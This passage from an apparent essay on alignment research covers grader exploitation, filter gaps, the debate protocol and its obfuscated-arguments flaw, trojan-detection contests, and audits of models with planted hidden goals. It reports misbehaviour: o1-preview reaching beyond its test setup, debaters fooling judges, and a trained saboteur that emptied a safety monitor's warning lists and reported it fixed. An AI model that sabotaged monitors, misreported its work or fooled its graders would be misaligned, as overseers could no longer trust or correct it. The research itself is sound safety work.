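A small calculation shows how much of each position survives. Suppose that one answer in a million fools an automatic grader into giving it top marks. A developer who generates a single answer will almost certainly never see this happen. If the developer generates a million answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability of keeping one that fooled the grader is

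1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Nobody in this example wants to fool the grader, so Yudkowsky is right that selection alone can find rare flaws. Pope is also right that selection does not become cleverer when the developer repairs the grader, whereas a human attacker might.

### A goal that nobody can define

Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 1982 definition of message privacy, later hoped to apply cryptographic tools to alignment, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (December 2025). But when she looked alignment up, she found "aligning with human values". "I don't even know what that means", she told the magazine, because human values seem to keep changing. If she is right, nobody can write a security definition for alignment as a whole, so anyone trying to break it has no exact claim to refute.

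The best reply probably came from the next work by Goldwasser and her colleagues, who studied the filters that companies put in front of language models to block forbidden requests. Companies like filters because they cost less than retraining a model, but to keep costs low, a filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. The researchers proved that any such filter leaves gaps, because the model can process some requests that the filter can't. In October 2025 a team led by Berkeley researcher Jaiden Fairoze reported getting past the filters on several commercial models.

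The proof assumes the list of forbidden requests is given, so it does not need a definition of human values. It does not show how hard the gaps are to find in a particular product, and it does not cover a filter as powerful as the model itself. But it settles a question about AI safety that people could otherwise have argued about indefinitely.

Much of alignment may be harder to divide in this way. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled*, would like developers to prove that their AI systems are safe, but concede that human intentions are difficult to formalise. They point to proposals for AI systems that remain uncertain about what counts as harm, estimate an upper limit on the probability that an action is harmful, and act cautiously. A breaker could attack such a limit by showing that harm happens more often than it allows. The breaker and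 the designer would still have to agree on which outcomes were harmful, though that might be easier than agreeing on a general definition of harm.

### Attacks that exist only in argument

Critics of a vague proposal may never be able to show that they have broken it. Arbital describes such disputes trailing off into "Does not / does too!", or ending with the designer saying that they never meant that. InstaHide's designers and Carlini similarly struggled to agree on what counted as a full break. Arbital recommends formalising proposals wherever possible. Hay's objection to AIXI was decisive because Hutter had specified AIXI exactly, so everyone could see that the consequence Hay pointed out did follow.

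lc (2023), in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, recommends demonstrations instead. "POC" stands for proof of concept, a working example of an attack, and the slogan is a rude way of telling people to produce one or leave. Security researchers give credit only after somebody has shown the failure, ideally in a real product. One reason is that many attacks sound convincing and then fail because of some small detail that the defenders had thought of. Another is that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so anyone who issues enough vague warnings can look wise.

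lc imagines a partygoer who warns the programmer of an early internet service that long messages might overflow its memory. In one version they only talk, and they agree on a defence against an attack that would not have worked. In the other, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it and finds that the original idea was wrong but the real flaw is worse. Their fix still fails some years later, but at least it dealt with something real.

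One reader guessed in 2023 that only 1,000 to 10,000 people in the world had the models, data and computers to produce such demonstrations for the most advanced AI systems. The reply was that researchers could start with openly available models, or build small ones with the flaw in question, just as the partygoer wrote a sample program.

Other security experts do not wait for a demonstration. OpenBSD's developers treat any crash as a security flaw, because it shows that the program does something they did not expect. MIRI also retells the story of companies that sent emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and received their misdirected messages, some containing bank statements. The companies could have avoided this by using an address they controlled, without first working out whether anyone would exploit donotreply.com.

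These two habits conflict most over failures that might appear only in AI systems more capable than today's. A demonstration may come too late, but people who accept arguments alone have no reliable way to reject the bad ones. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the second complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, writing that it relies on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The three have a stake in this, since critics say their own work in AI will destroy the world. But their complaint resembles Herley's about password rules. If an expert insists that no AI is safe without some precaution, an AI's good behavior so far cannot prove the expert wrong.

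### Three kinds of failure

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same security analogy for three situations: a person attacks the model, the model makes mistakes without an adversary, or the model works against the people testing it.

The analogy is closest when the adversary is a person trying to misuse a model. If a safeguard fails against 1% of attacks, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through, and can then share the method. Williams-King and colleagues find many precedents in the history of software. Language models receive the developer's instructions and the user's text in the same stream, without a firm boundary. Memory-corruption attacks exploit a similar confusion between commands and data. Memory errors make up about 70% of reported software flaws, and decades of research did not secure the languages that permit them. The lasting remedies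 were languages that prevent these errors and formal proofs that a program has none.

Companies have mostly added safety training to models they had already built. The paper compares this with adding security to the internet after it was built. For 22 months, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models with one short phrase. The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. Bounties and public contests suit this problem because others can usually check whether an attack worked.

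Pope's argument is strongest when there is no adversary. A 1% failure rate then means that about one use in a hundred goes wrong, and ordinary testing can measure that rate. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. Very low failure rates are still expensive to achieve. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to get down to 0.01 errors per 1,000 lines, or about four errors in total. At the usual rate of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines, the program would have had between 6,000 and 20,000.

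Strong selection makes accidents harder to predict, as in the example of the grader. When OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way to start it from outside the exercise, and so got further than the testers had intended. Williams-King and colleagues liken this kind of behaviour to that of network operators who announce false routes to divert internet traffic. The comparison is strained, because those operators have goals of their own, while o1-preview was pursuing the goal it had been given.

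Testing is least informative when the model may be working against the test. Malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's simulated computer, and behaves harmlessly if it is. A model that could recognise tests might do the same, and then 3,000 clean results would show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests assuming that the model has learned how the test works. Human breakers can help by building models meant to pass the test while hiding a planted goal, although planted goals may differ from those that arise naturally.

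*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, as saying that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and that the reverse is also true. He expects that if advanced AI systems could fail badly on their own, someone will probably cause the same failure on purpose first. That would give developers some warning, which is a reason to study human attackers even if one mainly fears the models. But an attacker's success is only a rough guide to what a model will do unprovoked. Pope observes that although users can trick ChatGPT into misbehaving, it does not steer ordinary conversations towards the inputs that would trick it.

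## AI safety via debate: a proposal broken and repaired, 2018 to 2026

Christiano also helped design an alignment method specific enough for others to attack. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge who knows less than either. The method was meant for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge directly, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Over the next eight years, researchers found a serious flaw in the proposal, published two repairs, and found and fixed a mistake in the second.

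### The rules

A debate works like this:

1. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often.

After training, developers can use a debater's answer without holding a debate.

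Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to see every argument about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the point that most hurts the other's case. This works only if, as *AI safety via debate* claims, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

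Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours debate because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but only between two in the debate, although the liar could pick the most promising false digit.

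### What perfect debaters could prove

The paper's main theorem relates the number of rounds in a debate to the difficulty of the questions it can settle. A judge working alone can answer easy questions. If one AI system proposes answers, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the knapsack problem. Each extra round of debate lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

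Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six:

1. She has to split her total, and says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure, because only 11 and 13 are prime.
2. She says that one is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure again.
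3. She says that one is 12 or 13 and one is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the second claim.
4. She says that 15 is the prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Sixteen numbers take four splits, and 2^100 numbers would take only 100. But at each split Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so he needs to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can do this.

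Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies and listed several ways debate might fail in practice. Judges might believe whatever they want to hear. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and start losing to liars.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, Christiano and others tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They wanted judges who could reason well but could not solve the problems alone, so they accepted people who got all five questions on a reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

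Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how dishonest debaters exploited one gap in the rules after another. Some avoided precise answers, so the team made both sides set out explicit claims and objections. Others used ambiguous words and chose the convenient meaning later. The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. (A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.)

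The team had no fix for the last strategy, which they published in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob can only point to a step at random, so a judge who checks that step finds the flaw 1% of the time. An honest argument would always pass this check, but a dishonest opponent could still insist that it had a flaw somewhere. A judge who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being honest should raise that to only 1/(1 + 0.99), or 50.25%, after the checked step passes. Finding the flaw with 95% probability would take about 300 debates that each checked one random step, which is more work than checking all 100 steps.

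Bob could check 100 simple steps himself, but not if the steps were hard to settle or far too numerous. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to produce such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it's the implication, and if A is false, it's the first assertion. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions with one falsehood among them. Seven levels give 128 assertions, and 20 give about a million.

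Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a much larger relative of RSA-129. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different, but they believed they could construct less obvious examples for all the physics problems they had been studying.

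They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify themselves. This reduces the guarantee from PSPACE to MA, a class that roughly covers questions whose answers have a complete proof short enough to write out and check. The 2018 theorem was still true, but it assumed idealized debaters that nobody can build, much as the proof for Bluetooth covered an idealized case.

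This break is harder to verify than a hash collision. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, the team replied that it had not tested this systematically. The post also gives no figure for how often dishonest debaters won.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, repaired debate by limiting how much work an honest debater has to do. In their simplest version:

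1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob goes through it and names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If checking the full argument takes T steps, each honest debater needs about T log T operations. The judge needs the same number of human judgements however large T is. The honest side always wins, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the 100-step example, Bob checks every step by predicting what a person would say about it, and the judge then checks the step he names. This assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

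People do not always give the same answer, so the researchers also proved a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine. She rejects a study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with Alice's prediction.

This version needs another assumption, because small errors in Alice's predictions could add up. It assumes that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. The debaters then need about K²T log T operations, the judge needs about K² human judgements, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. The researchers checked a version of this proof by computer. The number of judgements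 is fixed but can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. For a computer program, she would need to explain how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. The 2018 proposal was attractive because it seemed to remove the need to write out the long version.

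### Asking for probabilities

The second repair lets Alice break a problem into parts again, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
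4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. In each round Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she got the direction wrong.
5. In the last round a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the score depends on how far Bob was from that judgement.

To see why this helps, treat the argument with 100 steps as a single round. Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. If Alice says that this is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. She doesn't know where the flaw is, so her average gain is

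0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She does no better by saying that 99% is too high. Bob has made the lie worthless without locating it.

Unfortunately, Bob can give the same answer when all 100 steps are true, and an honest Alice then gains only 0.01. She does better with an argument that still holds if some of its steps are wrong. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and she claims that most of the research supports it. Her claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so if Bob denies it outright, he has to say that those studies have, on average, about a one-in-four chance of being wrong. She can then gain about 0.25 by picking one that he has underrated.

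The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. For the drug studies ρ is about 4, and for a chain of 100 necessary steps it is 100. The theorem has two parts, for a debate of depth d:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
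- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average score to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest score may be as low as 1/256, so Bob needs a very small η. Alice needs only enough computing power to split the claim and answer the subclaims. In the proof, Bob needs computing power proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question. He may also use Alice's abilities at every step. For ten subclaims, q × 2^(3q) is already about 10 billion, so Alice has to keep q small.

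An honest Alice may lose if her only argument is fragile, but that does not help a dishonest Alice win. The protocol is therefore safe even when arguments are not stable, though less useful. Mathematical proofs are a difficulty because they usually depend on every step. The researchers suggest having computers check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but called the paper's title a bit misleading. In her view, the protocol did not solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem was. Barnes also acknowledged that her own attack might not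 work for every claim, and that her honest debaters might have found sturdier arguments with better tactics.

### A mistake in the repair

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. The preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

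In October 2026 the three and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked on both repairs, published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which of her subclaims are true. If her conclusion depends too delicately on them, Bob can show this and win immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and they debate that subclaim in the same way, continuing until a person judges the last one.

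If Alice is lying, each round leads Bob to another lie with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per round, three rounds and ρ = 4, his chance is at least 1 in 64. A full search would cover 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. Repeating the debate makes him very likely to catch her. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

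Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol needs at least about ρ^d queries to find a flaw if its only information about human judgement is the verdicts people give when queried. When the best argument for a conclusion is a single chain of 100 necessary steps, no such protocol can do much better than checking the steps one by one. This comes close to proving the 2020 observation. To improve on this bound, researchers will have to assume something about how people reach their judgements.

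### Why debate could be broken

"AI safety via debate" (2018) specified the players, their moves and how one of them won. It also claimed that lying was harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest strategy that an honest opponent could not refute would therefore break the proposal by its designers' own standard, and researchers could recognize such a break without first defining human values. Because the paper's theorem specified the debaters' computing power, the people who repaired the proposal could see which assumption to change.

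The claim was still less exact than one about a cipher. Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to show whether it held in a given setting, and they did not say how often an honest debater had to win. Cryptographers had been able to show that AES fell below its promised level of security, but someone who found a successful lie could not show the same of debate, because it had no promised level.

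### From a protocol to a trained system

The theorems describe what good strategies can achieve, but developers have to find those strategies by training. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure for constructing him, but nobody can run the procedure because it needs the correct answers to the questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that work on scalable oversight should focus on what systems can learn, because being able to certify an answer is not enough.

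*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four claims that developers would have to support before relying on debate to keep an AI that does research from sabotaging its work. They would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim.

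Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first improvement. Results from two later experiments were mixed.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning the intended strategies. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works, and deny that the small scale of their experiment explains everything. But their result is weak evidence about larger models, because they used a model with only about a billion parameters. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of to win the game that the theorem describes.

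Brown-Cohen and Kenton report a larger experiment at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging.) Alice solved competition mathematics problems and Bob criticised her solutions. When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off above that peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

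However, Bob also learned to fool the judge. He used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that Alice's solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of his visible replies because Alice's accuracy collapsed in early tests without a limit. They acknowledge that the limit may also stop him from explaining real flaws. The game was simpler than either repaired protocol, so it does not test the theorems directly.

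A debate also needs a competent judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues its case without an opponent. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their good results are not evidence that the problem has gone away.

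The theorems allow for varied answers from human judges but treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so they offer no protection if most people share the same mistake. When a reader asked about such biases in 2025, Irving replied that they could make the result unsafe even if people judged every branch of an argument, though it might be possible to design protocols that withstand some kinds of shared error. He was particularly worried about using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, since people like to believe that new safety schemes will work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives its AI debaters instructions that fix the evidence and conclusion of each statement separately from its style, which allows a test of whether presentation alone can sway a judge.

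Even a perfectly honest debater may cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still reveal information in the transcript that it should have withheld.

### Who found the flaws

Barnes and Christiano, who broke debate, were also helping to build it. Christiano had co-written the original proposal, and the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI and interviewed her about her work on debate. They acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. They added the finding that people could often exploit it in ordinary language, in ways that were hard to distinguish from honest argument.

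They published the break as a forum post, whereas Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) published the first repair at ICML. Barnes still received lasting credit. Later papers cite her for the name "obfuscated arguments", and the paper on prover-estimator debate thanks her for probing its stability requirement. Chen, Li and Xun, who found the error in that paper, got a more conventional academic reward by becoming co-authors and then publishing their own protocol.

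The inventors of RSA had also attacked their own proposals, but outsiders then spent decades trying to break the one that survived. Debate has had much less attention from people who would gain if it failed. Brown-Cohen co-wrote both repairs, as well as the October 2026 protocol and the report on Google DeepMind's training experiment.

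## Contests and audits with planted flaws, 2022 to 2026

Debate had rules exact enough for critics to tell when they had found a way to cheat. Most alignment methods lack such rules, so researchers often test them with a substitute for a security definition: they plant a flaw in a model, hide it, and count how often other people find it. Karger and Schell did much the same to Honeywell in the 1970s with their trap door. Because someone knows the answer in advance, a judge can mark a searcher's report right or wrong without defining alignment.

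### Trojan contests

Several contests have used trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary testing misses the trojan.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The organisers trained thousands of small image classifiers. In the main track, half of them contained a trojan, and entrants had to rate how suspicious each one looked. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random trojaned classifier as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. In other tracks, entrants had to work out what the trojan did and where in the picture its trigger went.

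| Task | Organisers' best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned classifiers from clean ones | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the label that the trigger produces | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detect trojans built to evade detectors | 60.3% | 100% |

The trojans in the final round came from a track in which entrants tried to fool existing detectors. The best entries reduced those detectors to roughly chance performance, but two teams then built new detectors that perfectly separated one such set of trojans from clean classifiers. Evading existing detectors was therefore weak evidence that a trojan would evade new ones, just as a cipher that resists known attacks may still be broken by a new one.

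The evasion track also had a faulty winning condition. It rewarded entrants for pushing some detectors' scores below 50%, but a detector that is reliably wrong is still useful, because its owner can reverse its answers. The winning trojans beat the baseline even after the organisers allowed for this.

Entrants in the main track could study 1,000 classifiers that the organisers had already labelled as trojaned or clean, which a real investigator would not have. The winning team computed simple statistics for each layer of a classifier and trained a program to use them to tell trojaned classifiers from clean ones.

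The 2023 contest moved to language models. The organisers trained a model to respond to each of 1,000 secret phrases with one of 100 harmful outputs, using ten phrases per output (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). Entrants received the full list of outputs and 200 of the phrases, and had to find the other 800. They received separate scores for how often their phrases produced the right output and how closely the phrases resembled the planted ones.

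The top teams scored close to 100% on the first measure, but nobody scored above 17% on the second, on which random phrases scored about 14 to 16%. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found the best results comparable to a simple baseline of random sentences. Entrants had found hundreds of ways to make the model misbehave, but not the ones that the organisers had planted. This is enough to disprove a claim that nobody can make the model produce these outputs, but not to show what somebody did to the model.

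SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, hosted two contests in 2024. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the organisers trained five language models to drop their safety rules whenever a prompt ended with a secret string. Entrants looked for the strings, and a program scored the models' answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The planted strings scored −37.7 in total, the best entry scored −33.4, and prompts with no string scored +12.0. One entrant recovered one string exactly and another almost exactly. The top two entries relied on comparing the five models with each other, but the organisers point out that an investigator would rarely have such a set of models.

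The second contest tested interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside a model. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used an image classifier with 16 trojans, four of them secret. One secret trigger was a spoon, which sometimes made the classifier answer "lawn mower". Two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Entrants also produced pictures or captions to help the public pick each of the other 12 triggers from eight options. One entry beat the previous record of 49% correct, where guessing would give 12.5%. No tool helped much with triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

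IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a much longer programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a round on language models in which four teams' detectors scored perfectly. Every trojan in the official test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on 12 models whose trojans were too unreliable for the official test, the worst result was close to guessing. The evaluators could not have predicted from the official scores which detectors would fail. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, using less reliable trojans had made little difference.

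### Auditing games

Alignment researchers tend to worry more about hidden goals than about secret triggers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the goal of getting high marks from the system that graded it, whether or not its answers deserved them. They also trained it not to admit to this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

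The study introduced a technique in which an auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as someone else.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and enough experts for a meaningful sample are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can start afresh any number of times. A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential to finding the goal. The researchers had developed the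 investigator on this same game, so its results may not carry over to others.

AuditBench is a larger test than a single hidden goal. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. One planting method trains the model on example conversations, and the other, inspired by the 2025 game, uses documents that describe the behaviour.

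An AI investigator questions each model until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then makes ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any guess is right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
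| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the investigator less effective. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these. In other cases, a tool produced good evidence that the investigator could not interpret. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. An interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

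How the models were trained mattered as much as which tools investigators used. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and investigators are told to find it, so the benchmark can't measure how often they would accuse a clean model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audits. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

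Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models. An automated tool had already produced about 2,100 test conversations with each. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. The tool's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was easy to miss among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless versions behaved oddly. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test was easy.

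### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose that a tool finds ten out of ten planted flaws. If its true detection rate is p, and each flaw is an independent test, the probability of a perfect score is p^10. The 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 74%

A tool that misses a quarter of all such flaws would therefore still get a perfect score about once in 18 tries. The same reasoning gives these lower bounds for other results:

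| Flaws found | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Bowman's result is in the first row. The second row matches the result of another of Anthropic's AI auditors, which found seven of ten planted behaviours. Bowman also raised no false alarms on two harmless models, but with only two models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

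These figures are counts of different flaws, not of repeated attempts. AuditBench's 16 runs per model show how consistent an investigator is but add little information about flaws outside the benchmark's 14 behaviours. Likewise, the 42% success rate in Anthropic's earlier game is for a single hidden goal.

A developer also wants to know what it means when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects 74% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to

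(0.1 × 0.26) / (0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9) ≈ 2.8%

If it detects 22%, as in AuditBench's hardest group, the chance falls only to about 8%. The developer has to decide which figure applies based on whether the model's real flaws would resemble the planted ones.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model while both processed random web text. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the text had nothing to do with food.

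An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well.

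Planting a flaw can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that the training used to plant a flaw often damages the model. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted flaw, named by analogy with laboratory mice.) All 11 earlier projects the three researchers reviewed had measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

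Wang and colleagues took 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The new versions were better at conversation and reasoned more like the original model. The researchers then tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Its results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Something else about the training may explain these correlations, but they suggest that a tool can fail a test because the test model is broken.

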